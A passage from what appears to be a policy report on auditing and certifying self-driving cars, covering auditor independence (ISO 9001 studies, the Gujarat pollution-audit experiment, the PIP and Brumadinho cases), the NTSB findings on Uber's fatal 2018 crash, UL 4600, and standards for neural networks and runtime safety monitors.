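The suppliers that met the standard may have been selling more complicated parts, so this doesn't mean that ISO 9001 makes products worse. A fairer comparison covers only the part numbers that both kinds of supplier had delivered. Across those 5,794 deliveries, both groups had a rejection rate of 4.2%, so there was no sign that the standard had prevented rejections. But with samples of that size, a true difference of about one percentage point could easily go unnoticed, so the standard might still have prevented up to a quarter of the rejections.

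The study was a better test of the standard than of auditors, because a supplier could count as meeting ISO 9001 on its own assessment, without an outside certificate. Many of the suppliers also followed older military quality standards, so some in the comparison group had a different formal quality system.

*Fallacy of continual improvement in the longitudinal study of ISO 9001* (Yadav and Heriyati, 2023) followed six certified organisations over ten years, three with ISO 9001 and three with IATF 16949, the car industry's version. Both standards require continual improvement, but customer satisfaction and the number of departures from the standard found by auditors rose and fell in all six organisations, with no lasting improvement, and all six kept their certificates.

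Six organisations are too few to support a general conclusion, and there was no uncertified group to show whether companies without the certificate might have done worse. The number of problems an auditor finds also depends on how hard the auditor looks. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the certificate proves a company is improving.

None of these studies covers driving software, and none links certificates to recalls or accidents. They give governments no good reason to expect that requiring ISO 9001 of self-driving companies would reduce crashes.

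### Why auditors go easy on their clients

Suppose a factory needs an annual pollution report and can choose between two auditors. One takes every measurement, charges the full cost and may report that the factory is breaking the law. The other charges half as much and is known for clean reports. A factory that pollutes too much will hire the second, and so might a clean one that wants to save money. The first auditor then has to become more lenient or lose business, even if nobody offers a bribe. Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA faced a related pressure, but it came from their employer instead of a client.

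The Indian state of Gujarat had a market like this. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in air and waste water, and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards that already existed. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its approval for a false report.

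These rules didn't work, though they are sensible and many proposals for independent audits contain little else. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

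### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how the market operated. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half in a new system for two years and left the rest to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
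- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

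Rechecking one reading in five makes repeated cheating risky. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invented ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered repeat checks at factories that had hired their own auditors, without telling those auditors in advance. This let them compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

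| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit in repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in auditors' reports compared with repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of the soot and dust readings exceeded the limit, but in the repeat checks, 59% did. Honest errors would have gone in both directions. The auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

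The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution properly, so better training would not have solved the problem. Screening out dishonest firms might not have either, since the same firm could be fairly honest at one factory and not at another.

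#### Whether factories polluted less

More honest reports are useful only if they change what factories do. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. (J-PAL is a research network to which the four economists belong.)

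The fall in pollution is less certain than the result about false reports. It depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance.

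The improvement came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at about one factory in ten. Without a regulator willing to punish them, factories would have had little reason to care that the reports had become more accurate.

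#### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments mattered, because reported pollution at the factories in the new system jumped when those payments began. But they did not randomise that change, so something else happening at the same time might have caused the jump.

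They argue that each part would be weaker without the others. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would still win business, even with some risk of a repeat check. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody checked their work, a factory could secretly pay its new auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an honest auditor would lose money on every visit.

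Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audit. So a company can still pay for its own audit, as long as it can't choose the auditor or threaten to withhold the money. J-PAL gives no figures for how the statewide system has affected pollution. The earlier experiment was temporary and run by outside researchers, so it may have had closer supervision than a permanent programme.

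### Two failures of outside checks

Two disasters show how badly an outside check can go wrong. They involved TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, two separate German inspection companies.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. European law required an approved private body to assess its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled many implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. It knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptured implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

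Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it, was liable. In 2017, the European Union's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, though they had to act if they had evidence of a problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim later that year. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and held it liable to patients. European rules for medical devices now require surprise audits at least once every five years.

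The second disaster was in Brumadinho, Brazil, where a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD (a company that has since audited parts of Waymo's robotaxi operation) to assess the dam. The subsidiary had declared it stable the year before. Prosecutors allege that its engineers knew the dam fell short of accepted safety margins but approved it to keep Vale's business. They also accuse Vale of rewarding outside firms that approved its dams and punishing those that didn't.

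TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. In January 2023, a Brazilian federal court accepted homicide charges against 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD, which is not a finding of guilt. Relatives of a victim and the town of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where a court held a hearing in 2021.

The two cases need different remedies. If TÜV Rheinland's account is right, a more independent auditor who announced its visits and checked the wrong records would also have missed PIP's fraud. A surprise visit, or a chemical test of an implant bought from a hospital, could have revealed it. At Brumadinho, if the prosecutors are right, the engineers already had the information, and the problem was that Vale could replace them.

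Neither case shows how often outside audits fail, because people hear about a dam that collapsed but not about one that an auditor persuaded its owner to repair. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence, even though the stakes were lower.

### What to ask of an auditor of self-driving cars

The evidence favours an auditor whom the developer can't choose or dismiss, paid a fee that covers the work and doesn't depend on the findings. Ideally, a regulator would assign auditors at random. That was practical in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but far fewer firms are likely to understand driving software, and some of them may also want to sell the developer other services. Even with only three or four qualified firms, the regulator could choose the auditor, set the fee, and bar the auditor from consulting for the same company.

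Someone also needs to check the auditor's work. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings. The closest equivalent for a car would be repeating tests. Suppose a developer reports that its car stopped for a pedestrian in 998 of 1,000 simulated crossings, and the auditor accepts the figure. A government laboratory could rerun a random 200 of those crossings with the exact software version used on the road, and stage a few on a test track. It could also pick safety requirements at random and trace them to the code and the tests.

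Other parts of an audit are harder to repeat. Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a developer has thought of enough dangerous situations, and they can't settle it by measurement. A second opinion would still show where the first auditor had been unusually generous, but it would be a poor basis for setting an auditor's pay. Paying by the number of faults found would be worse, since an auditor could earn more from a thousand trivial coding violations than from one missing safety requirement.

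Auditors should make some checks without warning, and these should cover the product as well as the paperwork. At a robotaxi company, an auditor might visit the remote-assistance centre, or pick a car from the fleet and check that it runs the software version the company tested. Auditors should send the results directly to a regulator that can restrict the fleet. An ordinary ISO 9001 audit lacks most of this, since the company chooses and pays the certification body and usually knows when its auditors will arrive.

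## Uber's fatal test crash in 2018

In early 2018, companies could test self-driving cars in Arizona without an audit, an application or a safety plan, as long as someone sat at the wheel. On the evening of 18 March, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. It was the first fatal crash of a car controlled by an experimental automated driving system (ADS).

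The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had a record of what the software was doing before the crash, which nobody had for Toyota's Camry. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore gives the sequence of events to within tenths of a second.

### How the software lost track of her

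The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road.

To avoid a moving object, the software had to predict its path. It used the object's past positions, which showed speed and direction, and a "goal" that depended on how it had classified the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane could get the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as unknown got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each time an object's classification changed, the software treated it as new and stopped using its earlier positions.

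| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
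| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking from left to right across the road. Her last few positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that to work.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the street, because it assigned that goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have used her movement alone to predict that she would cross, but only if its classification of her had stayed the same.

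### Why the car didn't brake hard

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. But the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether, and otherwise to sound an alert and begin slowing gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

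Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because Uber had also limited the braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and it built up to that so gradually that it needed 1.4 seconds to get there. The tyres and road allowed about 9. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much each restriction mattered:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
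|---|---|
| What happened, with the pause | 39 mph |
| No pause, but Uber's other limits | 35 mph |
| No pause, and the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | 23 mph |
| Full braking at once | Stops just short of her |

The last row is optimistic, since real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations in how the woman walked, usually by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo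 had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the same car model either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

Uber solved the radar conflict after the crash by changing its own radars' frequency, so it could presumably have done so before.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause.

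It also put much of the responsibility on Uber. People are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, a problem known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it removed the second person so it could run more cars and gave the remaining operator a tablet for logging problems. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine. Uber should have known that the problem extended beyond one careless employee.

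The division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as an extra duty, without experience in safety management. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash. (The investigators ruled out drugs as a factor on her side. The pedestrian had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and they listed her decision to cross there as a contributing factor.)

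None of this broke a federal vehicle standard. The Volvo met all the standards when it left the factory, and none of them covered automated driving or required automatic emergency braking. Uber could therefore add its automated driving system and disable Volvo's emergency braking without asking NHTSA.

### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. Uber had already stopped road tests for nine months and closed its Tempe operation. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two operators in each car, used a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, and limited speed to 25 mph. It also set up a safety department separate from the developers. Uber expected the full safety management system to take four to five years.

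The NTSB judged that Uber had exceeded what its recommendation asked, a rating that only five other highway recommendations had earned since 2010. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed the rating in an interview published by Aurora (2021), the company that bought Uber's self-driving division. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure of the recommendation to April 2024, which doesn't fit with an interview in June 2021.

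The recommendations aimed at other companies were less successful. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. These assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. An NTSB investigator said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

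NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such reports and thought voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to openness and safety. It asked the NTSB to rate this reply as acceptable, but NTSB (2023) listed it as unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) found that there was still no standardised way to evaluate the safety of automated vehicles.

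But a reviewer can ask useful questions without an agreed measure of safety. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit after the Tempe crash, and all six companies that applied had to clarify their plans or send more documents before they got one. Nobody has measured whether that made the tests safer.

The NTSB also asked Arizona to require a risk plan from each company and have experts review it before testing began. By late 2019 the state had changed nothing, and the NTSB gives no closing date for either request. The NTSB made a similar request to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, which can only encourage states, asking it to urge all states to do the same. It closed that request as acceptable.

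### Would aviation's practices have prevented the crash?

This is a judgement about what might have happened, and knowing how the crash unfolded makes every missed chance look more obvious.

Coding rules would almost certainly not have prevented the crash. The car recorded no system failures and, as with MCAS, the investigators described software that worked as designed.

Tracing hazards to requirements would have had a better chance of finding the flaw. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators with dummies that stepped into the road, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers. But the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing there. An engineer who looked for the software requirement matching the hazard "car hits a person crossing mid-block" should have found the gap. Tests of such a requirement might also have exposed the lost tracking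 history if they included someone pushing a bicycle. In Uber's own simulation, its later software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

The best objection is that Uber could have produced a complete trace and still killed her. The system was experimental, and Uber expected it to have gaps, so it paid someone to sit behind the wheel. Its engineers could have completed the trace by writing "operator takes over" next to the hazard, much as Boeing's analysis of MCAS relied on a pilot to respond within four seconds.

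That objection is hard to answer if the trace is only paperwork. It is weaker if the company must also show that each safeguard works. Uber would then have needed evidence for "operator takes over", and its own recordings would have shown operators looking at their phones. If each change had also required a new hazard analysis, someone would have had to reconsider the operator's role when Uber removed the second person. A trace would probably have revealed the danger, but it is much less certain that Uber would have acted on it.

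An outside audit could have caught Uber's organisational weaknesses fairly easily. An auditor needs no knowledge of neural networks to notice that a company has no safety manager, or to ask for a random sample of the operator videos. Outside reviewers whom Uber hired after the crash recommended a safety management system and unannounced checks on operators, but they knew that someone had died, and their client wanted to hear what was wrong. In 2017, an auditor whom Uber chose and paid would have faced the pressures seen in Gujarat, and no regulator was waiting for the report. An auditor might also have missed the tracking flaw, which came from a combination of several reasonable-looking design choices.

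An audit with the power to stop testing therefore seems the most likely of the three practices to have prevented this death, mainly because it could have fixed how operators were supervised. The missing requirement would matter far more for a car with no operator.

### UL 4600

At the time of the crash, no standard covered how a developer should argue that a driverless car was safe. UL, the American standards organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, developed one called UL 4600 and published the first edition in 2020. It worked with Edge Case Research, the company of Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota.

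UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a safety case built from claims, and provides long lists of prompts, or topics that developers must consider when making their argument. Given a prompt about road users who break traffic rules, for instance, a developer would have to explain how the car handles jaywalkers or justify leaving them out. This partly addresses Van Eikema Hommes's worry that people writing a safety case look only for evidence in their favour, because someone else has chosen many of the awkward questions.

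UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* says the lists are not exhaustive and calls the requirements as a whole "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Developers have to add to the lists the hazards specific to their own car and the places where it drives.

The standard uses safety performance indicators to check whether the argument remains true once cars are on the road. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. Suppose Uber had claimed that its operators watched the road, and had set a limit of 5% on the time they could look away. The operator in Tempe looked away 34% of the time. Even a small sample of such trips would have shown that the claim was false and that Uber needed to re-examine everything that relied on it, including the one-second pause.

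The developer assesses its own safety case, and an independent assessor then examines it. As in ISO 26262, that assessor does not have to come from an outside firm.

UL 4600 does not prescribe a development process. Koopman, quoted by UL, explained that a safety case gives developers flexibility "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". A company that trains one large neural network and a company that writes most of its planning rules by hand can both use the standard if they can support their claims. This flexibility makes assessment harder, because the assessor has to judge whether an argument is convincing rather than check whether a team has carried out a list of steps.

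Even if the standard had existed in time, it would not have fully covered Uber's test programme. It assumes that no human is supervising the car, and the NTSB did not expect it to contain comprehensive guidance for testing. The engineering body SAE published guidelines for road tests in 2015, including advice on training and overseeing operators, but those guidelines were also voluntary.

UL 4600 is now in its third edition, from March 2023, which added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted it, because they can use its methods without claiming to meet all of it. Waymo, for example, has its own safety case. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discussed UL 4600 as one possible basis for overseeing how companies manage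 risk, alongside functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262) and the safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448). NHTSA has not made UL 4600 compulsory.

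## Attempts to certify neural networks in aircraft and cars

An ordinary written requirement might have closed the gap in Uber's software. Writing one for the previous step, deciding whether something is a pedestrian, is harder because a neural network usually makes that decision. Committees in aviation and the car industry have been working out what evidence to ask for instead. The car industry published a specification in 2024. Aviation's standard was still a draft in late 2026, and it is much stricter about where neural networks may be used.

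### Where the chain from hazard to code breaks

The hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian, so the software is required to identify pedestrians. DO-178C then calls for detailed low-level requirements, which are harder to write. "Has two legs" fails for someone in a long coat, and "is upright" fails for someone who has fallen over.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out that the standard also assumes engineers can specify a component completely and check each step against the specification. Drawing on earlier work, they argued that this may be impossible for categories like "pedestrian", which people understand partly through examples. Rules can cover a little of such a category, for instance by rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

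Engineers train a network on labelled pictures. The code that runs it is simple. For each artificial neuron, a typical program multiplies some inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The weights determine how the network behaves, and there may be millions of them.

MC/DC, the strictest test-coverage rule for aircraft software, is almost useless for a neural-network detector. The main decision in the code is whether a sum is negative, which has one condition and needs two tests, one for each answer. A single photograph would normally produce both positive and negative sums, so it could achieve full coverage. If an engineer then replaced all the weights with random numbers, the detector would be worthless, but the same photograph would still give full coverage.

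MC/DC also cannot expose unintended behaviour in a neural network, although Rushby saw exposing such behaviour as one of its benefits. If a network has learned to ignore crouching people, there is no stray line of code that would show it.

The committee writing aviation's new standard describes the problem in much the same way. According to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people design conventional software for other people to understand and audit, and its source code traces to what the system must do. A machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to a function. (EUROCAE is a European body that writes aviation standards.)

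### The ordinary code around the network

The aviation method is still worth using for the rest of the car's software. Conventional code reads the cameras, resizes the pictures, passes messages between computers and applies the brakes. Even a perfect detector will fail if that code gives it a picture half a second old, because a car at 34 mph moves more than seven metres in that time. Engineers can write a requirement for the maximum age of a picture, trace it to code and test it.

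The aviation draft therefore separates the learned part, called a machine-learning constituent, from the other software, which stays under DO-178C. The constituent contains one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Car engineers can divide a system in a similar way. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, begins by identifying which parts remain under ISO 26262.

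Part of the work on the network itself is also conventional. Engineers usually train a model on large computers and then translate it for a small chip in the vehicle, which can introduce errors. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running networks, explains that the aviation draft uses a W-shaped process for this reason. In the first half, engineers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it on the real hardware and verify it there, relying heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254.

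### How much of ISO 26262 fits machine learning

Salay and colleagues tried to measure how far the old methods reach. They found 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They then sorted the 34 by whether engineers could use them on a learned component:

- **Usable as they are.** Testing values at the edge of a range works on any component, because the tester doesn't need to look inside. Deliberately injecting faults also works, for example by changing some weights at random.
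- **Usable after changes.** Reviewers can't walk through a network line by line, so they would need another way to examine it.
- **Not usable.** A rule against giving one variable name two uses means nothing for a network.

About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, fell into the last group. The count treats every technique as equally important, which makes the standard look better suited to machine learning than it is. Many of the highly recommended techniques that still worked were for the lower ASILs, so the standard fit worse where the hazards were greatest. The researchers had also assumed that programmers would still write the architecture and use machine learning only inside individual units.

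They proposed defining techniques by their purpose. The rule about variable names exists to help reviewers understand the code, so a standard could instead require any accepted method that makes a component easier to understand. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, adapted each one for networks trained on labelled examples, and proposed new ones to fill gaps. It still described knowledge of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

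The 40% figure is out of date because it describes the 2011 text. Later work has focused on replacing the links that don't exist for a neural network, mainly with requirements on the data.

### Requirements on data

Here is how the new chain might look for a pedestrian detector, next to the ground spoilers on an airliner:

| Link | Spoiler software | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The panels rise in flight | The car hits someone at night |
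| Requirement | Extend only if armed and on the ground | Detect people up to 60 metres away at night, with no more than a stated share of misses |
| Detailed requirement | Which sensors to read, and how often | How many pictures the dataset needs of people at night, by clothing, posture and distance |
| Implementation | A line of code | A network trained on that dataset |
| Check | Tests of each condition | The share of misses on separate pictures, for each kind of person and setting |

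ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, includes links of this kind. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers must connect each AI safety requirement with its dataset requirements in both directions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how a reviewer checks that a dataset requirement is clear and verifiable, and then that it traces up to a requirement on the AI system.

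These records can reveal gaps. If a company moves its cars from a desert city to a snowy one, an engineer can start from "snow at night" in the list of operating conditions, look for the matching pictures, and may find none. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, similarly suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected and labelled its data and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

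A link to training data is weaker than the link to code it replaces, because code directly specifies what the software does, while a picture only gives the network a chance to learn something. Salay and colleagues warned that training can capture incidental details. If most of the people in the pictures are standing near crosswalks, the network may come to depend on the crosswalk to recognize a person. A complete set of links would not reveal this problem, but tests with people away from crosswalks might.

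The list of conditions will also be incomplete. Five kinds of light, five of weather, six of clothing, six postures and four distances make 3,600 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would be a manageable 360,000. But those pictures would include a person in a carnival costume, or one pushing a bicycle loaded with bags, only if somebody thought to list such cases.

#### What a measured error rate can show

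Learned components make mistakes, so engineers have to set a limit on how many they will accept. In their slides, SAE and EUROCAE even call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

Suppose a detector finds all 10,000 people in a test. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a detector with that rate would find all 10,000 about 5% of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 100 of those people used wheelchairs, the miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the overall rate is below one in a million would take about three million people without a miss. These figures assume that the test resembles the road and that the examples are independent, but successive frames of one video are not independent.

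A detector's miss rate on single pictures also differs from the car's collision rate. A car's camera might capture a pedestrian in ten frames before the car has to brake. If the detector had a 1% chance of missing the pedestrian in each frame and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 10⁻²⁰. But a detector that fails on an unusual coat in one frame will probably fail on it in the next, so the real chance could be close to the share of people wearing such coats. Results for each group and condition are therefore more informative than a single average.

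Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data could ever make the error rate low enough for the highest ASILs. They recommended backup measures, such as adding a second detector trained on different data and treating any disagreement between the two as a possible error. They also suggested limiting the learned component to behaviour already known to be safe, which is the idea behind a monitor.

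### A monitor for a learned planner

In a simple example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stopped van. A learned planner proposes a path and speed ten times a second. A small conventional program checks that each proposal would leave the car able to stop before the nearest object in its path. If a proposal fails this check, the program overrides the planner and brakes.

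With speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes act, and braking at *a*, the car needs this much room:

distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the delay is half a second, including up to a tenth of a second until the next check, and the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. The car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. When the van is 27 metres away, a plan to continue at the same speed passes the monitor's check. A tenth of a second later the van is 25.5 metres away, the same plan fails, and the monitor applies the brakes. The car travels another 6 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while braking, so it stops 75 centimetres from the van, however bad the planner is.

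The aviation method suits this program very well. The requirement is a formula, the code is short, and testers can try distances just above and below the threshold. It is the kind of small monitor that Rushby had in mind. But the promise depends on several assumptions, and good code doesn't make any of them true:

- **The distance is right.** If the monitor gets its list of objects from the same network as the planner, a van that the network misses is missing for both. The monitor could use raw lidar readings and treat anything solid as an obstacle, but then it may brake for a cloud of steam.
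- **The road has enough grip.** On ice that allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres.
- **Nothing new enters the path.** If someone steps out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 31 mph. To be able to stop within 10 metres, it would have to pass every parked car at 19 mph or less.
- **Stopping is safe.** On a motorway, a false alarm produces the unintended braking that ISO 26262 grades ASIL D. Engineers therefore need strong evidence that the monitor will not brake without cause, as well as evidence that it will brake when it should.

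Rushby's method of multiplying failure rates applies only to dangers that the monitor's rule covers. This monitor does not stop a planner from driving too slowly onto a motorway or blocking a fire engine.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that a safety monitor that overrules the car's planner too readily leaves the car stuck in traffic, while one that is too lenient lets unsafe plans through. A monitor can also hide a poor planner by preventing the crashes that would expose it. They want researchers to report what triggers the monitor, how often it intervenes, and how this affects progress and comfort. A regulator could reasonably ask companies for the same information, since a planner that needs overruling more and more often is getting worse even if the car never crashes.

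Companies use monitors, but not always simple ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "AI-based" safety layer, separate from the driving model, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Using AI may make this layer much better than a stopping-distance formula at judging complicated scenes, but Waymo then can't rely on the classical argument that the monitor is simple enough to verify completely. It needs evidence from tests and data for the monitor as well as for the driving model.

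In Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA describes a more conventional arrangement in a Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a learned driving system runs next to a "classical safety stack". The underlying operating system conforms to ISO 26262 at ASIL D, so the old standard still applies to part of the system, but conformance doesn't show how well the network drives. The car also won a top European safety rating, but that rating covers crash protection and driver assistance in a car with a human driver, so it is weak evidence about what the safety stack would do without one.

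### Aviation's draft standard and the European regulator

A joint committee that SAE and EUROCAE formed in 2019 is writing a standard that will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The seventh draft, from 2025, covers only models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze, so an aircraft could not keep learning in service. The draft does not cover human factors or information security.

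The draft also goes no higher than software level C, the level for failures with "major" effects. A company can't use the standard for software that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B, because the committee considers the technology too new to take that risk.

If a driverless car's pedestrian detector fails, someone could die, so the detector would probably belong above level C on aviation's scale unless an independent system could catch its mistakes. Building it like aircraft software would therefore mean not relying on the network alone. Supporters of the aviation approach may welcome that requirement, but it restricts the design and could not be met with more paperwork.

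The work has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples are due in June 2027, as is a report on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards.

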